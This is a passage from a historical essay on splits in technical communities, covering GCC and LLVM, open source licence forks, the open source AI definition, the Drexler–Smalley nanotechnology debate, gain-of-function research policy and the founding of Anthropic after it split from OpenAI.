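Apple hired Lattner, and in November 2005 he offered to combine LLVM with GCC. *LLVM/GCC Integration Proposal* (Lattner, 2005) described a version of GCC in which LLVM could optionally replace the later stages, with only about 4,000 lines of code needed to translate between the two. Lattner released this code under the GPL and said he believed LLVM's copyright would be assigned to the FSF by its developers if people wanted LLVM to be a long-term part of GCC.

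GCC's developers doubted that they could manage to adopt LLVM. In the exchange *Thoughts on LLVM and LTO* (2005), Diego Novillo said that the plan seemed to involve "starting from scratch" and that their resources were limited. A colleague replied that the plan was no more revolutionary than a rewrite they had already been through. LLVM was also unfinished and still lacked support for debugging.

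Stallman learned of the offer only in 2015. He wrote in *Contributing LLVM.org patches to gud.el* (2015) that he was "stunned" and, with hindsight, wished the FSF had accepted. One correspondent told him that the developers had turned the offer down for technical reasons, and another that the talks about copyright had petered out. He did not know which account was right.

#### Licence or architecture?

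Apple's next step was to replace GCC's front end as well. On 11 July 2007 Lattner (2007), in *New LLVM C front-end*, announced that Apple had approved the release of Clang, a front end for the C family of languages, under LLVM's licence. Later that month, in a talk at Google, Lattner (2007), in *LLVM 2.0 and Beyond*, gave four reasons for writing it:

- GCC could not meet the needs of programming tools that search code, find bugs or rename variables.
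- It threw away information about the source code as it read it.
- Its front end was hard to learn, and "implementation and politics limit innovation".
- It was slow and used too much memory.

Lattner compared Clang with GCC 4.0 on a standard Apple header file, a list of definitions that many Mac programs load. The file and everything it pulled in came to 12.3 megabytes. Clang read it 2.5 times as fast as GCC. GCC's internal representation took up about ten times as much space as the source, while Clang's was 30 per cent larger than the source.

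Lattner's list did not include the licence, but the project's other explanations do. LLVM's *Clang* gives "a license that is compatible with commercial products" as one reason for starting the project, along with better error messages and integration with programming tools. LLVM's *Clang vs Other Open Source Compilers* lists the licence among eleven advantages over GCC, and most of the others concern design. For example, GCC reduces "x-x" to 0 as soon as it reads it, so a tool that renames variables never finds the x.

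Apple also stayed on an old version of GCC for years. A reader's comment on LWN's *Emacs and LLDB* (2015) attributes this to the licence, since later versions came under GPLv3. That is plausible, because Apple stopped at the last series released under GPLv2, but a reader's comment is weak evidence of the company's motives. The final text of GPLv3 cannot have prompted Apple to start Clang, because the FSF published it only twelve days before Clang was announced. However, drafts had been public since early 2006, so Apple's lawyers could have anticipated the change.

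GCC's licence is hard to separate from its architecture because Stallman used the architecture to protect the licence. In the late 1980s, the computer company NeXT wanted to keep its Objective-C front end for GCC proprietary, but the FSF made it release the code under the GPL. If outsiders could connect their own modules to GCC without merging the code, a similar company might avoid that requirement. ITPro's *GCC and LLVM* argues that GCC's tangled structure pushed people who extended it toward releasing their work under the GPL, and made GCC difficult to adapt for proprietary use.

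By 2007 some GCC developers wanted to allow plug-ins, separate modules that extend a program. Joe Buck, quoted by Taylor (2007) in *Progress on GCC plugins*, explained that the reason for the delay was not technical. Stallman was worried that plug-ins would make it too easy to join proprietary code to GCC. Ian Lance Taylor, quoted by Kenner (2007) in *Progress on GCC plugins*, feared instead that new programmers would learn on other free compilers and GCC would become irrelevant. GCC allowed plug-ins in 2010, under terms meant to discourage proprietary ones.

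The permissive licence probably mattered to Apple, which wanted to build a compiler into its own programming tools and sell them without releasing their source. But many of Lattner's complaints, including GCC's slow front end and its loss of source information, had nothing to do with licences. The licensing and technical explanations are connected because the FSF's policy kept GCC difficult to take apart for longer than was technically necessary.

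Accepting the 2005 offer might not have kept Apple in GCC. The offer covered only the optimiser and code generator, so GCC would have kept the front end that Lattner criticised in 2007. Apple's engineers would have had more reason to repair it, but they would still have needed the FSF to relax its policy.

This is the clearest case of redirection in software. Apple, an outside sponsor, made Clang possible, and compilers became collections of parts that other programs could use. Two newer programming languages, Apple's Swift and Mozilla's Rust, were both built on LLVM. In *Emacs contributions, C and Lisp* (Stallman, 2015), a University of Pennsylvania researcher named several projects there that had passed over GCC because LLVM's architecture was more open. Stallman (2015) objected that LLVM, though free software, "replaces GCC with a non-copylefted program".

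The split between LLVM and GCC was unusual because LLVM began outside GCC with new code instead of a copy. GCC also survived. Lattner told Slashdot in 2017 that the two projects had helped each other, and that Clang's clearer error messages had prompted GCC's developers to improve theirs.

### When the owner changes the licence

In recent years, companies that own popular open source projects have caused new splits by changing their licences. A firm develops a program in the open and earns money by selling support or a hosted version. Amazon or another large cloud provider then sells its own hosted version, often without contributing much code. Under pressure from investors, the firm releases future versions under a licence that restricts competitors.

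In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counts about 18 projects that companies had moved since 2018 to licences that don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The database firm MongoDB began the trend that year. A company can make this change only if it controls the project and has the necessary rights over contributors' code, which it often gets by requiring them to sign an agreement.

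MongoDB's license change did not lead to a fork, but later changes did at three other projects: Elasticsearch, a search engine; Terraform, which sets up computing infrastructure; and Redis, a fast database that keeps its data in memory. Foster used the public record of commits, the changes developers make to the code, to see who moved to the forks. In the table, regular contributors are people with at least ten commits to Elasticsearch, or at least five to Terraform or Redis.

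| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner dropped the open licence | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork launched | 12 April 2021, by Amazon | 5 September 2023, under the Linux Foundation | 28 March 2024, under the Linux Foundation |
| Regular contributors from outside the company, year before | 3 of 70 | 2 of 23 | 12 of 18 |
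| The same, after the change | 2 of 67 in a year | 2 of 26 in a year | 0 of 7 in six months |
| People working on the fork in its first year | 7 Amazon employees wrote 80 per cent of the added lines | 31 people at 11 organisations, none of them from Terraform | 52 people at 13 companies, 22 of them from Redis |
| Original open source again | 29 August 2024 | No | 1 May 2025 |

Of Redis, Elasticsearch and Terraform, only Redis lost an existing community of outside developers. Employees of Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Ericsson and other firms had made 54 per cent of its commits in the year before the licence change, and most of them moved to the Valkey fork. Elasticsearch and Terraform had few outside developers, since employees of Elastic and HashiCorp wrote nearly all the code. Users forked those programs and had to learn unfamiliar code. OpenTofu's supporters, backed by more than 100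 companies, first asked HashiCorp to reverse Terraform's licence change, and forked Terraform when the company did not.

All three forks had sponsors with a business to protect. Amazon was already selling Elasticsearch as a service. Employees of Spacelift, which sells tools for managing Terraform, wrote more than half of the lines added to OpenTofu in its first year. Large cloud providers paid many of Valkey's developers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts projects for many companies, let rival firms cooperate without one of them being in charge. OpenSearch, which Amazon owned, attracted fewer outside contributors. Amazon's regular contributors still wrote 63 per cent of the lines added in the year before the company handed the project to the foundation in September 2024.

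Compatibility also made switching easier. The developer Vivian Voss argues that most forks die quietly, and that Valkey and OpenTofu succeeded because their interfaces with other software were narrow and stable. Valkey could load Redis's data files and work with the same client programs, and OpenTofu could use Terraform's files and plug-ins. Users were therefore much less locked in than typists were to their keyboards.

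Elastic and Redis both returned to open source by adding the AGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its source code to users. Both projects had previously used permissive licences, so these were not full reversals. The returns also don't prove that the forks forced the companies to retreat. When they returned, both companies said the restrictions had worked, since cloud providers now maintained their own versions, though Redis admitted that it had damaged its relationship with its community. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) gives dates for all three disputes and lists no such return by HashiCorp.

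The restrictions may not have achieved much commercially, either. Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens of the research firm RedMonk, who found no evidence that changing a licence improved a company's financial results.

These splits changed who controlled the software more than what it did. The forks began as copies of the originals, and their sponsors wanted to keep offering the same service. Some technical differences have appeared since. OpenTofu, for example, can encrypt the files in which it records a system's state, a feature that Terraform users had requested for years. Commit counts cannot show whether a project has taken a new direction, and they leave out planning, testing and help for users.

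### How often do forks survive?

The best broad evidence on the fate of forks dates from 2011, when Robles and González-Barahona searched the English Wikipedia for software forks and, after checking each one, kept 220. Technical reasons, such as a feature that the original developers refused to add, were the most common cause of forking, at 27 per cent. Legal issues, including licences, accounted for 11 per cent, and disagreements within the team for 7 per cent.

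In 44 cases the original developers had stopped work or seemed about to, so the fork continued the project instead of splitting it. Excluding these cases gives a better picture of what happens after a quarrel.

| Outcome by 2011 | All forks | Without the 44 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions still active | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork still active | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original still active | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
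| Neither still active | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| Merged again | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

Both projects therefore survived in more than half of these splits, and the fork was only slightly more likely to fail than the original project. The sample overstates how often forks survive, however, because people are unlikely to write a Wikipedia article about one that failed within weeks. Any recent activity also counts as survival, so a project with one remaining developer is treated the same as one with hundreds.

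Forks that merge again rarely combine their code. In 1997, for example, some GCC developers, frustrated by slow and closed decision-making, started a fork called EGCS. It proved technically better, and in 1999 the GNU project adopted it as the official GCC and dropped its own version. The split changed both the pace of the work and who was in charge of it.

A licensing dispute can drive away most of a project's contributors. In 2004 the leader of XFree86, the software that drew the windows on most Linux screens, adopted a licence that was incompatible with the GPL. Developers and nearly all the sponsors moved to a fork called X.Org, and XFree86 died out.

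### What counts as open source AI?

The OSI's latest dispute is about what "open source" should mean for AI. An AI model consists largely of weights, numbers that a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data. Companies such as Meta have published the weights of their models and called the models open source. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code, and some of the licences limit who may use the models.

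The OSI's board approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), to meet the definition developers must release the weights, the code used to build and train the system, and the code for creating its dataset. They must also release the training data or, where they cannot distribute it, enough information for others to reproduce it. OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* notes that Meta's models do not qualify.

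The exception for data caused the quarrel. The OSI gives several reasons for the exception. Patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records but not to publish them. European copyright law permits some training on protected works but not redistributing them. Large collections inevitably include some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI thinks discovering it should not disqualify a model.

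Its other argument comes from the GPL, which defines source code as the preferred form for making changes. According to *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, a complaint on the OSI's own forum, the organisation's head, Stefano Maffulli, had said that data was essential for studying a system but was not the preferred form for modifying it. Developers can adapt a model by training it further from its weights. The poster replied that most developers disagreed with Maffulli, and that a definition cannot promise the freedom to study a system while letting its makers withhold what people need to study it.

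Critics also offered compromises. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposed requiring the datasets but accepting data that people can read without having full rights to reuse it. As a precedent, it cites Debian, whose members voted in 2022 to include some proprietary firmware in their installer after resisting it for twenty years. Another post, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, answers the objection that datasets are too large to share by pointing out that Amazon's cloud service hosts Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, for free.

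This compromise would work for public web data but not for medical records. The OSI's exception covers both, but it lets developers withhold data they could have published. Reproducing a large dataset from a description is also much harder than downloading it.

The dispute has reopened old divisions. The critics include Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock of OpenUK, a British industry group. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that neither had changed their mind a year later. Some critics object to using the phrase "open source" for AI at all because they fear it will lose its meaning. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licences, questioned in *OSI AI* (2024) whether the OSI could claim authority or consensus after so much public disagreement. The OSI has kept the definition and says it will develop it as the technology changes.

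In 2026, what counts as open source matters most in European law, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open source models from part of its paperwork. The Act sets its own test, which requires a free licence, public weights, and information about the model's architecture and use. It requires a public summary of the training data, but not the data itself. Companies can therefore obtain the exemption without satisfying either the OSI or its critics.

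The argument has had little visible effect on what people build. Companies that release only weights have commercial and legal reasons to keep their data private, however the OSI classifies their models. Two research groups, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, had chosen open data without needing the OSI to require it. The Allen Institute trains its OLMo models entirely on open datasets, and EleutherAI has released an openly licensed collection of text called the Common Pile.

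## When has a split changed a technology, and does the pattern hold in other cases?

Some disputes among specialists have changed a technology's design, and others only its pace or its ownership. The table compares eight of them.

| Dispute | Options open | Who decided | Direction | Pace | Control | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Publish or withhold | Laboratories, then journal editors | No clear change | Officials took an interest months earlier | Physicists censored their own journals | The war |
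| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Fusion bomb or better fission bombs | President Truman | None | None | None | The Soviet atomic test |
| Livermore, 1952 | Proven or riskier warheads | Atomic Energy Commission, under Air Force pressure | Compact warheads | Some years faster | Two laboratories, not one | Military demand |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–81 | Natural or synthetic genes | NIH | Synthetic gene for insulin | Seven-month pause, then delays at universities | A company won the insulin race | Genentech's single goal and faster chemistry |
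| Encryption, 1994–97 | With or without recovery keys | Congress, courts, standards writers | One PGP feature left undocumented | Little | Little | Online commerce |
| Bitcoin and Ethereum, 2016–17 | Bigger blocks; reversing a theft | Miners, developers, users | Small rival chains kept other designs | Little | Unchanged on the main chains | Buyers stay where other buyers are |
| GCC and LLVM, from 2005 | One large program or reusable parts | GCC's developers, the FSF, Apple | Toward reusable parts | Probably faster | Apple escaped the GPL | LLVM was better designed |
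| Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis, 2021–24 | Open or restricted licence | Owners and cloud providers | Little | Little | Shared with the forks' sponsors | Cloud providers had businesses to protect |

Changes in control can last long after the dispute that caused them. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, still apply to NIH-funded laboratories, although NIH (2026) proposed a replacement in August.

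Livermore and LLVM are the clearest redirections, and three conditions held in both:

- The technical choice was still open.
- The dissenters could carry on the work somewhere else.
- An outside sponsor or a gatekeeper took their side.

Bitcoin Cash met all three conditions and still attracted few users, so the conditions don't guarantee success. Dissenters also don't always have to leave to change a technology. The biologists whose rules favoured synthetic genes never split into separate groups, and the critics of PGP's recovery feature won the argument inside the standards group. LLVM fits the pattern only loosely, since it began outside GCC.

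The conditions are also easier to recognise afterwards. The Air Force looks like an obvious sponsor partly because Livermore eventually succeeded. And a pattern drawn from eight disputes will fit most of them, so it should be tested on a dispute that wasn't used to form it.

### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed making complex structures with machines that hold reactive molecules precisely in position to bond. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called these machines assemblers, predicted that they would make almost anything cleanly and precisely, and warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. Drexler called the field nanotechnology. Other researchers then applied the word to all kinds of work on very small structures, so he renamed his own goal molecular manufacturing.

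Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He had taken up nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book, but in 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, he said, a machine would have to control every atom near the site. That would take several "fingers", which would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. The atoms would also stick to the fingers carrying them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

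Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. That December the magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed it with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, position molecules without them.

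Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He asked Drexler to describe any other chemistry he had in mind.

Drexler said his designs contained no enzymes and no roaming robots. He imagined a desktop factory in which conveyors bring molecules to tiny positioning arms. To add carbon to a product, for example, an arm would press a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the surface, twist 90 degrees to break half of the double bond still holding the group to the arm, then pull to break the rest. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Small machines would also be very productive, because parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often and so make a million times as much for their weight.

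Smalley accepted that an arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and that guiding them takes something very like an enzyme. He thought very few reactions would work reliably without one.

The dispute depended on how long that list was, and neither man could establish it. Drexler had done calculations but had not built a working device, and Smalley was relying on his experience of chemistry rather than on proof. Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with hardly any. But that finding falls far short of showing that a dry machine could make a useful range of materials.

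Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law to expand the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme that Smalley had championed. One version ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to a 2004 New Atlantis essay sympathetic to Drexler, legislators changed this late in the process to a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade group, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" was responsible.

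Companies selling better sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers did not want the public to associate them with self-copying robots. Smalley also feared that talk of such dangers would threaten support for the field. Drexler thought false reassurance would bring a worse backlash, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament.

Despite the change of wording, the National Research Council examined Drexler's ideas in its 2006 review of the programme. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions that the systems he proposed would achieve. It favoured funding experiments, but no large federal effort followed.

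The three conditions correctly predict that Drexler's side would fail to redirect nanotechnology. They had an institute but not the laboratories to carry on alone, and the sponsor backed their opponents. This is weak support, though, because if the machine they proposed was impossible, they would have failed with any sponsor. Other countries had their own nanotechnology programmes and no reason to obey the NanoBusiness Alliance, and none of them has built a molecular factory. Technical difficulty is therefore a better explanation than lobbying, although American scepticism may have influenced other governments.

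Although he lost the dispute, Drexler probably had more effect on the pace of nanotechnology. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his own work in the field. When the House debated the nanotechnology bill, one congressman looked forward to "an age of self-replication". Legislators funded ordinary materials science partly because they had heard about the more exciting prospect of self-replicating machines.

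### Should anyone make a virus more dangerous?

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The controversial ones make a virus or bacterium spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species, usually to learn what changes might arise naturally. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. An American biosecurity panel judged both studies too dangerous to publish, then reversed its decision in 2012 after seeing revised versions. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers meanwhile stopped such work voluntarily until January 2013. The government issued new rules the following month.

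The truce did not last. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani calculated the risk using the infection rate in American high-containment laboratories, about 2 per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have almost a 20 per cent chance of infecting at least one worker. Most such infections would go no further, but one with a strain bred to spread might start a pandemic.

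In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten samples of smallpox. On 14 July, Lipsitch and 17 others formed the Cambridge Working Group. The group warned that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week on average (Cambridge Working Group, 2014). It wanted a halt to the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until someone had weighed the risks and benefits and checked whether safer experiments could answer the same questions.

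A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon defended the research, arguing that its benefits are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes them hard to assess in advance, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, from CIDRAP's infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The critics could answer that an uncertain benefit does not justify a risk to people who never agreed to it. Biologists in the 1970s had settled a similar argument by trying some of the feared experiments in a secure laboratory. Flu researchers could not do that, because nobody can safely test whether a strain that spreads between ferrets also spreads between people.

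In October 2014, three months after the two groups formed, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Officials knew about the dispute, but the laboratory accidents had also alarmed them and would have led to a safety review even if virologists had been united. The critics most likely influenced the decision by turning concern about careless laboratories into a pause on a particular kind of experiment. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing proposals one by one. By 2019 the government had cleared Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to resume their bird flu work.

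#### The order of 2025

The Covid pandemic, and suspicions about research in Wuhan, made this a much larger political argument. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced stricter rules, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). They never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a replacement within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and issued the policy on 20 July 2026.

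The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work that has any of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. These outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The ban does not cover purely computational work or privately funded research, and according to the policy, extending it to privately funded research would require further legislation.

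Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the suspension of flagged projects will lift only when both are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still showed those projects as paused. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) puts their number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

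Lipsitch had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order. He later said that implementation of the finished policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. The critics of 2014 had given officials vocabulary and arguments, but the pandemic and a change of president explain the 2025 order much better than the critics' campaign does.

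#### What the virologists' dispute changes in the pattern

Lipsitch's side slowed the research without breaking away from the field. Both camps kept their university posts and applied to the same funders, so by a strict definition they were factions and not a schism. Lipsitch's side did have the support of a gatekeeper, and there was an open technical choice, since researchers can study many of the same questions with weakened viruses or single proteins.

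This suggests that whether dissenters need to leave depends on what they want. Teller wanted to build something, so he needed money and a laboratory. Dissenters who want others to stop need help from someone with authority over everyone doing the work, and they lose influence if they leave. Szilard had no such person to turn to in 1939, but a year later Breit had the journal editors. The 2014 funding pause could affect even Fouchier's work in Rotterdam because the NIH paid for some of it, but it could not stop a laboratory with other backers.

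A group that wins over a gatekeeper also loses control of the result. The critics asked for a careful assessment of a few dangerous viruses and eventually got a policy covering any harmful organism. Likewise, the biologists at Asilomar did not intend to favour synthetic insulin genes.

### The disputes that nobody remembers

Ten disputes are a small sample, and they were chosen partly because they are famous. Suppose that 100 technical communities split, and that only ten of the splits changed a technology. If historians write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, readers will know of 17 splits, of which eight, or 47 per cent, changed a technology. The true rate is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but the real bias is probably in the same direction. It also affects the evidence for the three conditions, because unknown factions may have had an open choice, a way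 out and a rich sponsor and still achieved nothing.

Readers of an article about scientists who feared their own work, published by the research group AI Impacts, suggested adding the quarantine of the Apollo astronauts and the debate over editing human genes with CRISPR. Both are useful comparisons because neither produced a lasting split like the one at Los Alamos. Most scientists agreed after 2015 that it was too early to edit embryos and use them to start pregnancies, though the Chinese researcher He Jiankui did so in 2018.

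Calculations have often settled fears of catastrophe. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere because the reaction would lose heat too quickly. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory asked a committee whether its new particle collider could create matter that would consume the Earth. The committee found no credible danger, and the collider started running the next year. Nearly all the specialists accepted these answers, but virologists have no agreed way to put a value on an experiment's benefits.

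People also often abandon technologies without any schism. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Missiles could do the job better, and the shielding that protected the crew was very heavy. If many technologies are abandoned because of cost or better substitutes, a faction that opposed one of them deserves less credit for ending it.

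A fair sample would start from a list someone made without knowing the outcomes, such as every proposal a funder received or every fork on a code-hosting site. It would include quarrels that ended in reconciliation, communities that faced the same choice and stayed together, and countries other than the United States. Histories of the car and disk drive industries come closest to this, because economists tried to trace nearly every firm that entered them.

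Researchers could also record disputes before anyone knows how they end. Mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, is a good candidate. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make such organisms, warned that the microbes might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating them, and Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether to ban the work now. Nobody has made a mirror microbe yet, so a historian could record today who the factions are, where they could go and who might fund them.

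## Did the split between OpenAI and Anthropic change the course of AI?

In December 2020 a group of senior staff left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are now frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Journalists, courts and a share prospectus have recorded the split in unusual detail while the two companies are still competing.

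### Companies founded out of worry

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, thought AI was the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Big Technology (2025), Elon Musk feared that Google could gain control of AI and decided to fund a competitor. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, and Altman later led it.

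| Company | Founded | Aim at the start | Main outside sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Build general intelligence | Private investors, then Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Keep AI out of one company's hands | Musk, then Microsoft |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Study safety on leading models | Investors worried about AI risk, then Amazon and Google |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Build safe superhuman AI, with no products on the way | Venture capital firms |

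OpenAI's founders had wanted to limit Google's power, yet Google later put $3 billion into Anthropic.

Safe Superintelligence grew out of OpenAI's board crisis. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which included the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2025) repeats a report that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work). The Information reported that the board asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to replace Altman and merge the two companies, and that Amodei declined. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to choose a leader,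 but the staff and Microsoft could have carried on without them. Sutskever left the following May and founded Safe Superintelligence in June.

### Why did the group leave?

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice-president of research. Big Technology reported that the company gave him 50 to 60 per cent of its computing power to build GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Other people decided when to release models and how the company presented itself. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with him, recalls spending half his time trying to convince colleagues and half working.

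The founders' accounts emphasize the ideas behind the split. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group shared two beliefs, that larger models would keep improving and that size alone would not give them good values. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were "running towards something versus running away from something". By June 2026 Dario was blunter, telling an interviewer quoted by Business Today (2026) that there was no point in arguing when "you don't trust them".

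Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former staff of both companies, and her account, republished by To Vima (2026), describes real disagreements about safety. In 2016 OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued that AI's makers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

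Both sides wanted to build larger models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted OpenAI to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020.

Amodei says the common belief that the group left over Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in 2019 is false, and points out that he helped to commercialise GPT-3. He did object to the terms of the investment. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. According to Tech Brew's report on a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, Amodei demanded that the deal protect this "merge and assist" promise, but Microsoft obtained a veto. Hao adds that dissenters felt Altman had let them think they had a say until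 it was too late to change anything.

The quarrel was about control and status as well as safety. Amodei kept Brockman off the language project and was angry when Altman and Brockman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Another meeting ended in shouting after Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, then denied having named his source. Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. By Hagey's account, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman.

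The concern about safety could still have been sincere, since someone who thinks colleagues will mishandle a dangerous technology has good reason to want authority over it. The New Yorker obtained Amodei's notes from those years and memos that Sutskever compiled later, which it called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever had stayed at OpenAI in 2020 but came to a similar view, which makes it harder to attribute the split to Amodei's pride. OpenAI told Big Technology that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

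The most convincing account is that the group disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about releases and partners, distrusted them, and could not get enough authority to overrule them. Rising costs explain why they left when they did. One of them told Hao that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive, so "we're on a clock". In Klepper and Thompson's model of spinoffs, the cost of starting a firm is fixed, but a rising cost gives dissenters a reason to leave early.

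### Did the split bring AI forward?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it began offering Claude once public products had nearly caught up with the model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year later Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot and told staff to launch their own within weeks. The company had been preparing a more powerful model, GPT-4, but used an older one for ChatGPT.

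If the report is right, the split both delayed and hastened the chatbot boom, in each case by a matter of months. Had Anthropic released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public would have met a capable chatbot four or five months earlier. Had OpenAI not feared a rival, it might have waited to release its own until GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint could delay the boom only as long as OpenAI also held back, since either company could start it alone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

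The delay did impress people outside Anthropic. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper that contrasted the delay with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her for the paper a few weeks before the board dismissed him.

Anthropic soon stopped holding back. In the spring of 2023 it told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as any then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. In October 2024 it became the first of the leading companies to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. By then Google, Meta and others were competing too, so the race would have been fast even without Anthropic. The split also divided a strong team, and OpenAI might have moved faster if it had kept the people who built GPT-3.

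### Did Anthropic build a different kind of AI?

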